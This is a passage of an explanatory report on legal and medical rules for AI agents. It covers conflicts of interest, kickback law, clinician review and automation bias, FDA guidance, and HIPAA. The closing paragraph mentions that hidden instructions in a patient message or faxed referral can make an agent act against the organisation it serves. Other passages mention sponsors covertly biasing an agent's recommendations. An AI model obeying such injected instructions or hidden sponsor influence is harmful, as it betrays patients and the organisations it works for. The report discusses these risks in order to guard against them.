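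A firm can delete an agent's notes but can't make a paralegal forget, so an agent is easier to screen in that respect. But a firmwide agent may work on all of the firm's matters, while a paralegal works on only a few, and this makes screening harder. The firm can avoid most of this difficulty by using a separate copy of the agent on each side of the screen, with its own memory and search index. If the firm has trained a model on the hospital's documents, deleting notes won't be enough, and the firm may have to stop using that model on the nurses' case.

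The firm also has to be able to prove that the screen works. Under the ABA's Rule 1.10, it must describe the screening procedures to the former client, and on request the screened lawyer and a partner must certify that the firm has followed them. A partner cannot honestly sign that certificate without knowing whether the agent could search the new lawyer's notes. The partner would have evidence to rely on if the firm restricted the agent's access on the day the new lawyer arrived and kept the access log.

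### The same vendor's agent on both sides

An AI agent used by opposing firms can resemble either a shared research database or a consultant advising both sides, depending on how the vendor runs it. Opposing firms have long used databases such as Westlaw without seeing a conflict of interest, but they would not accept one consultant privately advising them both on the same lawsuit.

The rules do not directly settle whether an AI agent can create a conflict of interest. Rule 1.7 concerns the lawyer's loyalties, and the AI vendor is not a lawyer. ABA Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008), on outsourced legal work, advised lawyers to verify that the provider was not also working for their clients' adversaries on the same or a related matter. That was practical when there were many small providers. Applied literally to AI, the advice would often be impossible to follow, because only a few companies make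 the leading models and competing legal products may run on the same one. The opinion's stated concern was wrongful disclosure, so it makes more sense to ask whether information can pass from one side to the other.

Courts have faced a similar question about experts who switch sides. They generally consider whether the first party reasonably believed it had a confidential relationship with the expert, and whether it disclosed relevant confidential information. In *Gordon v. Kaleida Health*, a 2013 federal case in New York, a document company had scanned and coded records for a hospital group and later worked for employees who were suing the group. The judge refused to disqualify the company because its earlier work had been largely clerical. Lawyers usually reveal far more to a legal AI agent than to a scanning service, because they ask the agent about the weak points in their case.

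These facts would probably decide which comparison fits:

| Fact | Closer to a shared database | Closer to a shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| What the product retains | Each firm's files, prompts and notes stay separate | Notes, examples or training carry one firm's work into the other's product |
| What the vendor's staff do | They maintain the service and cannot open customers' files | One engineer sets up both firms' agents for this case |
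| How the vendor earns money | Both firms pay an ordinary subscription | The vendor takes a share of what one side wins |
| How the two agents interact | They exchange messages that both firms can see | The vendor's system privately suggests a settlement figure to each side |

When opposing firms use the same AI agent, the main risk is that the product retains one side's information and exposes it to the other. If information can't pass between them, shared use is usually harmless. Firms can easily overlook the vendor's engineers, who are often sent to adapt an agent to a large case. An engineer who has spent a month building one firm's trial strategy into its agent should not do the same for the opponent. A firm can require in its contract that the vendor assign different staff to each side and disclose any financial interest in the outcome.

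Even with perfect separation, the woman's lawyer could ask her agent what settlement it would recommend to a landlord in this position. If the landlord's lawyer has asked the same model, the two answers may be close, and she will have a good idea of the advice he received. It's hard to call this a breach of confidentiality, because she has taken nothing from his files and lawyers have always predicted what a competent opponent would do. But the prediction could become uncomfortably accurate if both sides follow the model's advice without changing it.

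### How little bar guidance covers conflicts

Bar bodies have written much less about conflicts than about false citations or confidentiality. Conflicts are not among the six areas in ABA Formal Opinion 512. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* lists competence, diligence, confidentiality, candor, supervision, communication and compliance with law as the duties that AI may not displace. The list does not include conflicts.

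The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2024-5 includes the conflict-of-interest rules. Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2024-5*, a summary by a legal information site, lists Rules 1.7 to 1.12 among the duties that a lawyer using generative AI must consider. Those rules also cover former government lawyers and former judges. The parts of the opinion most useful for conflicts address them only indirectly. *Legal ethics in the AI era* (Black, 2024) reports that the committee wanted firms to maintain internal confidentiality protections even when they use a "closed" system limited to their own databases. The committee also wanted firms to supervise intake chatbots because they risk creating a prospective-client or lawyer-client relationship. These measures address leaks across internal screens and disclosures by prospective clients, but neither settles when a firm must give up a case.

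A New York State Bar Association task force told lawyers in an April 2024 report to identify and address any conflicts that may result from using AI, according to Esquire Solutions' *New York’s Legal Leaders Issue AI Ethics Guidelines*. The association did not issue a separate guideline on conflicts, 7A, until October 2026. The accompanying commentary takes up about one page of a 96-page document, compared with about nineteen pages on competence and twelve on supervision.

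This is understandable, because lawyers using a drafting tool rarely create a new conflict, and a firm that discovers one at intake usually just declines the work, whereas fabricated cases have embarrassed the profession publicly. As more firms let agents speak to the public and search across matters, they will need guidance that does more than list rule numbers.

### When a firm has money in the product

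A firm may also have a conflict because it profits from the agent. In April 2025, the law firm A&O Shearman and the legal AI company Harvey announced agents for tasks such as antitrust filings and loan review. Harvey would sell the agents to other firms and share the revenue with A&O Shearman. Such an arrangement can give lawyers a good reason to build something useful, but it may also give them a reason to recommend their own product when a cheaper or safer one would serve the client better.

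Rule 1.7 covers a lawyer's financial interest in an AI agent as a personal interest that may materially limit the lawyer's work, and its comments warn against referring clients to a business in which the lawyer has an undisclosed financial interest. If the firm sells or licenses the agent to a client, Rule 1.8(a) will usually also apply. The terms must be fair and set out clearly in writing, the firm must advise the client in writing to consider independent legal advice, and the client must consent in a signed document. A few shares in the agent's vendor held through a pension fund would not normally matter.

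The conflict is most serious after a mistake. Suppose a firm owns 10% of a vendor whose agent misses a filing deadline. The client may have a claim against the vendor as well as the firm, and a lawyer who gives honest advice about the claim against the vendor would reduce the value of the firm's investment. The firm should disclose its stake before using the agent on the client's work, and should tell the client to get separate advice if something goes wrong.

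The closest ethics opinion concerns investments in legal businesses generally. According to JD Supra's *Innovating with Caution*, the New York City Bar Association considered in Formal Opinion 2024-4 when New York lawyers may hold a financial interest in "alternative" legal businesses that operate lawfully elsewhere. Some places allow nonlawyers to own such businesses, but New York does not. A lawyer with a stake in one that sells AI-based services would have to consider both the ownership rules and the personal conflict of interest.

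### Practice Fusion and paid prompts

A clinic's software can have divided loyalties even when its clinicians have none, as a case that predates current AI agents showed.

Practice Fusion supplied electronic health records software to small medical practices. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted seeking and receiving almost $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for adding an alert about pain to its software. The manufacturer was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty later that year to charges that covered these payments.

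The alert appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. It encouraged the doctor to assess the patient's pain and listed treatments, including extended-release opioids. According to the court papers, the alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, and doctors who received it prescribed these opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Practice Fusion had told the manufacturer to expect a good return because doctors would prescribe more. The Justice Department also said that drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind the company's alerts, decided which patients would trigger them, and sometimes wrote the text.

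Of the $145 million, about $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and about $118.6 million settled civil claims. The civil claims also covered payments from other drug companies and allegations that Practice Fusion had improperly obtained government certification for its software, so the total doesn't measure the harm that one alert caused. The comparison of prescribing rates doesn't prove causation, since the alert was aimed at patients with pain. But prosecutors did not have to show that a particular patient had received the wrong drug, because accepting the payment was itself the offence.

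### Kickback law and an agent that orders

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, seek or accept anything of value in return for ordering or recommending items or services that Medicare or another federal health programme covers. Many courts have held that a payment is illegal if even one of its purposes was to influence such orders. The maximum prison sentence is ten years.

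Suppose a drug company pays a vendor $2 each time its agent renews a prescription with the company's brand instead of the generic. The agent cannot form criminal intent, but the drug company and the vendor can, and they have agreed to exchange money for prescriptions. If some of the patients are on Medicare, this is close to a textbook violation of the federal Anti-Kickback Statute. A flat annual fee would not necessarily make the arrangement lawful. Practice Fusion had to settle even though it received a sponsorship fee rather than a commission on each prescription. A vendor can take a fair fee from a drug company for real services, such as software maintenance, but not for favourable recommendations.

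A physician who knows nothing about the payment has probably not violated the statute, which requires knowledge and intent. Her position changes if she accepts something in return. For example, a laboratory might give her clinic a free agent that orders all blood tests from that laboratory. The software is valuable, so the clinic may have accepted a kickback. A federal exception lets some donors give a clinic health records software if the clinic pays at least 15% of the cost, but laboratory companies do not qualify.

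The financial risk is larger under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from false bills. A bill to Medicare is false if it includes something "resulting from" a kickback. Federal appeals courts disagree about what this means. The First, Sixth and Eighth Circuits require proof that the order would not have happened without the kickback, while the Third Circuit accepts a weaker connection. It is hard to prove what a human prescriber would otherwise have done, but an investigator with access to an agent could run it again on the same patients without the sponsor's instructions and count how many orders change.

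That kind of test may be the only way to find the influence. Doctors using Practice Fusion could see the alert, whereas a sponsor could influence an agent less visibly, through the agent's instructions, the documents it searches or its training. The influence might only tip the agent towards one drug when two are equally suitable, so each order would look reasonable alone. A hospital could compare the agent's choices with its physicians' earlier prescribing, and its contract should require the vendor to disclose every payment connected to a recommendation.

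### Sponsored content in clinical AI

Advertising already pays for some clinical AI. OpenEvidence, which answers physicians' medical questions with references to published research, is free to verified clinicians in the United States and earns money from advertising, including from drug companies. A labelled advertisement next to an answer is much less troubling than a payment that changes the answer. Medical journals have carried drug advertisements for generations, but their readers can skip them, whereas a physician using an AI tool sees the advertisement while choosing a treatment. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said they would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health.

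A 2024 federal rule requires certified health records software to let users see who developed certain decision-support tools and who funded their technical implementation. That information would have been useful to Practice Fusion's customers. The rule does not cover a separate AI tool that a physician opens in a browser. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the rule's "model card" disclosures for AI as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

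Another federal programme, Open Payments, publishes what drug and device companies pay physicians and teaching hospitals. It would not normally list a drug company's payment to a software vendor, so a patient could find out that a company bought her doctor a $20 lunch, but not that a manufacturer had paid to influence the agent that renewed her prescription.

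## What must a clinician check when an agent does clinical work?

When a physician signs a note, message or order that an agent prepared, it becomes the physician's own work. The signature protects the patient only if the physician can spot the agent's errors, which gets harder as the agent does more. Medicine has no single counterpart to Model Rule 5.3. Its rules on delegation come from licensing laws, hospital policies and payment rules, nearly all of which assume that the delegate is a person.

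### How medicine delegates

State law sets each profession's scope of practice, the tasks its members may perform. A registered nurse can assess a patient and give a drug a physician has ordered. A medical assistant, who in most states holds no licence, can measure blood pressure but can't interpret the reading. The Medical Board of California, for example, does not let medical assistants triage patients by phone on their own, because the law does not authorise them to interpret data or diagnose symptoms.

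Written protocols let a delegate act without asking each time. Under a standing order, an emergency nurse can perform an ECG on any adult with chest pain before a physician arrives. Medicare's conditions for hospitals require the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy to approve such orders in advance and review them regularly. Physicians use their judgment to set the criteria, and the nurse decides whether the patient meets them.

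Trainees work under closer supervision. A resident, a physician in specialist training, writes notes and orders under an attending physician, who often has to countersign them. Even with a countersignature, Medicare generally pays an attending for a resident's visit only if the attending was present for the key part, with an exception for some primary care clinics.

A physician who delegates work remains responsible for it, but a licensed delegate is responsible too. A nurse who receives an order for ten times the usual dose has to question it, and she could lose her licence for giving that dose. If an agent takes over her part of the work, the physician loses a colleague who had a duty to object.

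### Where an agent fits

An agent fits best where a protocol already determines the decision. In December 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared one such product from the company UpDoc. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol governs the decisions, with a clinician supervising. Physicians can read and approve such a protocol in advance. If an agent instead reasons afresh about each chart, physicians have no criteria to approve, so they have to check its individual decisions, as an attending does with a new resident.

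The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license physicians, treats AI as a tool and avoids these comparisons. Under its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and should answer for any harm. Boards should scrutinise a tool more closely as its functions come closer to practising medicine. A physician who follows a recommendation should be able to give a reason for it, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If nobody can trace how the software reached its answer, the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of that answer and explain why acting on it met the standard.

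A physician who departs from the AI's advice should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. This requirement may encourage physicians to agree with the AI, because they have to write an explanation only when they reject its advice. It also depends on the physician seeing each recommendation, but an agent may make dozens of smaller choices before it produces one, and the physician may not see those.

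The FSMB, whose position does not bind any state board, asks boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine, so that the boards keep oversight of those who provide care, "human or otherwise". It also wants hospitals that choose AI tools to train physicians and give them reports on how each tool performs. Muoio (2026) reported in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the American Medical Association published its own framework on responsibility in October 2026. The association has proposed sharing responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians, according to *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026).

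What a physician can realistically check depends on the task:

| Task | What the clinician sees | What they sign | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes | A finished draft, often after the patient has left | The note | Something the patient said that the draft leaves out |
| Drafting replies | The patient's message and a suggested answer | The reply | A confident error that only the chart would reveal |
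| Triaging messages | An inbox in the agent's order | Usually nothing | An urgent message far down the list |
| Proposing orders | An order with a short justification | The order | A result the agent never read, or an option it dismissed earlier |

### Visit notes

The strongest evidence in favour of review comes from clinical notes. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on software that drafts notes from conversations during visits. But speech recognition tries to transcribe every word, so a mistake such as "hypertension" for "hypotension" appears on the page. Newer tools summarise the conversation, and *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the clinician has to notice something that is absent.

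Suppose a patient mentions, while putting on her coat, that she has stopped taking her water tablets. The agent's draft note reads well but leaves this out. The physician will probably remember the remark when checking the draft before the next patient comes in, but probably not when checking twenty notes at seven in the evening.

In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, editing the drafts from twenty visits would take an hour and a half, which gives a busy physician a strong reason to skim. A rule that requires review should also specify when it must happen, because the physician's memory of the visit is often the only thing to check the draft against.

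The FSMB says physicians must still review records that AI creates. Inadequate records were already a basis for 6% of medical boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

### Replies to patients

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

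The study was small, and physicians may take more care with real patients. But more than a fifth of the study's drafts were faulty, and people usually become less alert when errors are rarer. If 5% of drafts were wrong, a physician who handled 40 a day and missed two thirds of the errors would send more than one faulty reply a day. A physician's approval is therefore weak evidence that a message is correct.

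In studies of real clinics, clinicians do not simply send what the software writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. But a physician can shorten a draft and soften its tone without noticing that it names the wrong drug. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) described a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context. A reviewer can't supply that context without opening the chart, which takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

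Unnecessary drafts make the problem worse. At a large New York City health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Clinics could save staff some attention by having the software draft replies only to messages that someone intends to answer.

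### Sorting messages by urgency

Triage differs from the first two tasks because the agent's decision takes effect without anyone signing off on it. If an agent ranks a message about "a bit of tightness when I climb stairs" below forty requests for forms, a physician may not open it for days. The physician may not think of the ranking as a clinical decision.

Scheduling can have the same effect. *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, a 2026 article, reports that Duke Health intends to use agents to handle cardiology scheduling requests autonomously. An agent that offers a patient with new chest tightness an appointment in three weeks has decided that he can wait. A medical assistant in California who did this might be exceeding what the law allows, so a clinic should not assume that scheduling is purely administrative.

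There is little evidence from real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE, a Google system, interviewed 100 primary care patients before their visits and ended each conversation with possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. None needed to be stopped, but zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3% of conversations needing to be stopped. No patient needed emergency care, so the study could not test the most important decision in triage, which is whether to send a patient there. Clinics could not afford to have a physician watch every conversation, and the study does not show how AMIE would perform without one.

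When an agent triages messages, the clinic has to check the ones it ranked as unimportant. A nurse could read a random sample of them every day, and fixed rules could send any message that mentions chest pain or suicidal thoughts straight to a person. The sample would show how often the agent is wrong, but it would not catch every urgent message in time.

### Proposed orders

Many medical agents can take only predefined actions and need explicit human approval for the high-impact ones, according to *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 viewpoint article. For the blood-pressure drug, the approval screen might read "Renew for 90 days; last visit in March; last potassium normal." Each statement is true of the clinic's own records, but the screen would look the same if a scanned letter from another hospital, which the agent could not read, reported a dangerous potassium level.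 To catch the problem, the physician needs the agent to add that it found one document it could not read.

Decision2Care, the agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, gives clinicians some of what they need to check its work. It chooses from a fixed set of options and records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option. A clinician can then approve, modify or reject the proposed order. Reviewers can remove a test result from the chart and run the agent again to see whether it was relying on that result. The researchers have evaluated the system only on past cases, so they do not yet know how clinicians would use the record, how long that would take or whether patients would benefit.

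Rejecting a bad proposal may not solve the problem. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined what happened after an AI system made its first error in a case it worked through in stages. Without intervention, 24% of these errors were gone by the next stage. Rejection alone did about as well, resolving between 16% and 32% of errors across three collections of cases. A structured correction resolved between 67% and 79%.

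However, a new potential harm followed 28% to 33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of the bare rejections. Annotators also judged that 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. For example, if a physician tells an agent that it has overlooked a patient's kidney disease, the agent may fix the dose but cancel a drug the patient still needs. A rule based on human approval should therefore require the physician to say what was wrong and to review the whole revised plan, including the parts that looked fine before.

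### Whether clinicians resist wrong advice

Review fails partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion too readily, which training does not eliminate. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

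*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. But it suggests that a hospital can't rely on a training course to make its reviewers dependable.

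Experience helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Having the most senior physician check an agent's work would therefore still let many errors through, and an agent's good early record may make its later errors harder to catch.

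Clinicians vary in how much they defer to AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, compares its results with those of an earlier study by Küper and colleagues. The pilot's participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. In the earlier study, 223 dermatologists classifying skin images relied on AI very little. People may resist bad advice better when they can judge the evidence for themselves. If so, a specialist looking at an image is a better safeguard than a generalist reading an agent's summary of a chart.

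Clinicians may not learn an agent's weaknesses by working with it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. All the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this even though the treatment results gave them the information they needed. A hospital should therefore measure an agent's errors directly rather than wait for its physicians to notice a pattern.

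Changing what the reviewer sees may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and, for each case, a confidence score with a red, amber or green light. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so wrong advice could still get a green light if all three made the same error.

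*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that a second reader improves clinical safety only if the two readers fail on different cases. Suppose a physician and an agent each miss 10% of dangerous results. If their errors are independent, both miss the same result only 1% of the time. If both miss the results buried in scanned letters, that rate stays near 10%, and the physician's review adds almost nothing. A hospital can check how much the errors overlap by comparing the physician's and the agent's errors on past cases.

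Review can also make good advice worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The model performed well alone, so the physicians evidently did not take full advantage of it. This is the best argument against requiring a human decision at every step, and it gets stronger as models improve. It is less persuasive for agents that work from real charts, which often lack relevant facts that a written test case would usually include.

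Together, the trials support keeping human review for high-risk actions, but they don't support treating a signature as proof that the review happened. Hospitals could test reviewers by planting errors in drafts, as researchers could test lawyers, provided the hospital stops any faulty draft before it reaches a patient. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, with software that projects images of weapons onto their X-ray screens.

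### What the FDA expects of decision support software

Federal device law also relies on the clinician's review. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, which means its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exclusion:

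- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

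To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that software list the information it needs, describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. Software that flags a low potassium level when a physician prescribes the heart drug digoxin can qualify, as can a set of standard orders from which a clinician chooses. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for software that recommends just that option, provided it meets the other conditions.

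The test concerns how the maker designed the software, and a product can pass even if most physicians never look at the explanation. The FDA does account for automation bias. It treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The law firm Covington pointed out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not explained when a decision is "time critical". Renewing a blood-pressure drug isn't medically urgent, but a physician with 80 renewals to approve before lunch may have only a few seconds for each.

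Agents fit these conditions poorly once they act. A draft reply that a physician reads is a recommendation to a professional. If the agent sends the same medical advice directly to the patient, the exclusion no longer applies, because the FDA treats software that advises patients this way as a device. An agent that places an order by itself is also hard to describe as supporting a professional's decision. The guidance is not binding and does not discuss agents, so developers have to infer from its examples how it applies to them.

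The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI, described in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper does not change FDA policy. Each function's rating would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm an error could do, according to Innolitics. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would then assess the product somewhat as physicians are assessed, with standard tests followed by evaluation in increasingly realistic settings. For agents, the tests would cover whether they recognise errors in the software they use and stop for a human before taking irreversible actions.

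This would rely more on the agent's competence and less on the reviewer's alertness, which fits the evidence from the trials. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Telling patients

State laws differ on whether a clinician's review removes the need to tell patients about AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI produces for a clinic, hospital or physician's office. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. Messages about administrative matters, such as appointments and bills, are also exempt.

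Texas has no such exemption for AI in diagnosis. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI to help with a diagnosis or recommend treatment must tell their patients and review every record the AI creates. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment no later than the day treatment begins, except in emergencies.

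The FSMB goes further than either state's law. It says physicians should get a patient's consent before using an AI tool in their care, and should explain when and how they use AI and what it can and cannot do. It also wants boards to write disclosure guidelines that do not create unnecessary administrative work.

California's exemption makes sense if the physician has really adopted the message as their own, and patients would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every message. But all the faulty replies in the 2025 simulation would have qualified for the exemption, because a physician had read each one. A patient who doesn't know that software wrote a message has less reason to question an odd instruction. A clinic could keep a short notice on reviewed messages that change a patient's treatment, with a phone number for someone who can open the chart.

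## What do health privacy rules require of an agent that reads patient records?

An AI agent has to read a patient's record to renew a prescription or draft a visit note. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has no separate rules for AI agents and places its duties on organisations, not software. A hospital therefore has to know what an agent can open and which companies receive patient information when it runs.

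### Whom HIPAA covers

HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs the use and sharing of protected health information, meaning health information that identifies a patient. It applies to health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data into standard formats, and providers that send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. These providers include nearly every hospital and most clinics.

An outside company or person becomes a business associate when they handle protected health information while working for an organisation covered by HIPAA. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the examples of a billing service, an independent medical transcriptionist and a lawyer whose work for a health plan involves patient information. A law firm that runs an agent over a hospital client's medical records therefore has HIPAA duties as well as its ordinary duty of confidentiality.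 A hospital's own staff are not business associates. If the hospital runs a freely available model on its own computers, and no outside company can reach the data, there may be no business associate.

Two exceptions to the contract requirement do not seem to cover an AI vendor. A hospital needs no contract to send a chart to another provider, such as a specialist, for treatment, but a software company does not become a provider just because its product helps with treatment. A hospital also needs no contract with a conduit that only carries information, such as the Postal Service or its electronic equivalents. An internet company that only carries encrypted traffic may qualify, but a company that runs an AI model does more than carry the chart, because its computers have to process the words to produce an answer.

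The hospital's contract with the vendor must describe how the vendor may use the information, forbid other uses unless the law requires them, and require appropriate safeguards. The vendor must also report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. It may use the information only for the hospital's purposes, apart from running its own business. A vendor that wants to train a general model on the charts will therefore usually need the patients' authorisation, or the hospital's permission to remove identifying details first. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) that hospitals consider writing limits on training into the contract, along with a right to audit the vendor.

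### One appointment, four organisations

A hospital might use an agent to book a patient's heart scan. The agent's vendor may have built it on another company's model and connected it to an online scheduling service. Under HHS's 2013 rules, a subcontractor that handles protected health information for a business associate is itself a business associate. Each company therefore signs a contract with the next one down, and the hospital does not have to sign one with the model provider.

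| Link | What passes along it | Who needs a contract | If the contract is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to agent vendor | The man's chart | The hospital and the vendor | The hospital has shared the chart unlawfully; the vendor still has a business associate's legal duties |
| Agent vendor to model provider | The parts of the chart in each prompt | The vendor and the model provider | The vendor has broken the rule; the hospital may have to notify patients |
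| Agent vendor to a scheduling service it chose | Name, phone number and type of scan | The vendor and the service | The same as for the model provider |
| Hospital to a scheduling service it already uses | The same details | The hospital and the service | The hospital has broken the rule, even if its contract with the agent vendor is sound |

An appointment can disclose health information, since a man's name next to "echocardiogram" reveals that a doctor is worried about his heart. The scheduling service is still the easiest link to overlook, because an appointment looks harmless and connecting the service may take a single click.

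A missing contract can be expensive even if nobody misuses the data. In 2016, Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle a federal case after it gave a company X-ray films and related information on about 17,300 patients without first signing a business associate contract. The company was going to convert the films to digital images and keep the silver in them.

### What the agent may open

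HIPAA generally limits the use and sharing of patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. An agent that books heart scans needs the patient's contact details and the physician's order, but not a psychiatrist's notes about the patient.

The limit on how much patient information can be used or shared has an exception for information that a provider requests or receives for treatment, so a cardiologist can ask another hospital for the whole chart. Within a hospital, the limit still applies, and the hospital must decide which roles need which information. It can let treating physicians open entire charts if its policy explains why they need to. The agent vendor is not a provider, so the hospital can't rely on the treatment exception when it sends charts to the vendor.

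A hospital can also restrict an agent too much. If it blocked its renewal agent from all outside correspondence to protect privacy, the agent would again miss the scanned letter about the patient's potassium. The minimum necessary for a safe renewal probably includes that letter. The agent does not need every chart in the hospital, though, and can have access for one task at a time, as in a law firm.

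### Why an agent needs its own login

HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic records, requires hospitals to give access only to the people and "software programs" they have authorised. Hospitals must also assign each user a unique name or number, log activity in systems that hold patient information, and regularly review the logs. The rule defines a user as a person or entity, so it isn't certain that an agent counts as one. Some hospitals may be tempted to let an agent use a clinician's existing account because this is quick to set up.

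Suppose an agent uses Dr Shah's login to prepare renewals. Tuesday's log shows that Dr Shah opened 212 charts, including her neighbour's. The hospital's privacy officer can't tell whether she was snooping or the agent opened the chart because the neighbour had asked for a refill. Hospitals often catch snooping by looking for unusual activity, but 212 charts in a day is normal for an account that an agent uses. The log may also show that Dr Shah signed a renewal at 12:14, but not whether she saw it.

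The shared login causes more trouble after a privacy breach. Suppose the hospital discovers that for two weeks the agent has been copying details from one patient's chart into messages to another. The agent opened 400 charts in that time and Dr Shah opened 300 others. The hospital has the burden of proving that it sent every notice the law requires. If its log can't show which of them opened each chart, it may have to investigate all 700 and notify patients whose records the agent never opened.

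A borrowed login also lets the agent do everything the clinician can do in the system. For controlled drugs such as opioids, this conflicts with a separate federal rule that forbids prescribers from sharing the password or security token they use to sign electronic prescriptions.

The better design is to give the agent its own identity and log each action with the agent, the clinician it was working for and the task. Even then, the hospital's log will show which charts the agent opened but not what it sent to the model provider or the scheduling service. The vendor holds that record, so the hospital's contract should guarantee access to it.

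### Risk analysis and breach notification

The Security Rule requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to electronic patient information, and measures to reduce them. A hospital can start by tracing one of the agent's tasks from beginning to end, as with the heart scan, and asking at each step who could see the information or interfere with it. Hidden instructions, which can make a legal agent act against its own firm, could reach a clinical agent through a patient's message or a faxed referral. A risk analysis written before the hospital bought the agent won't cover this risk.

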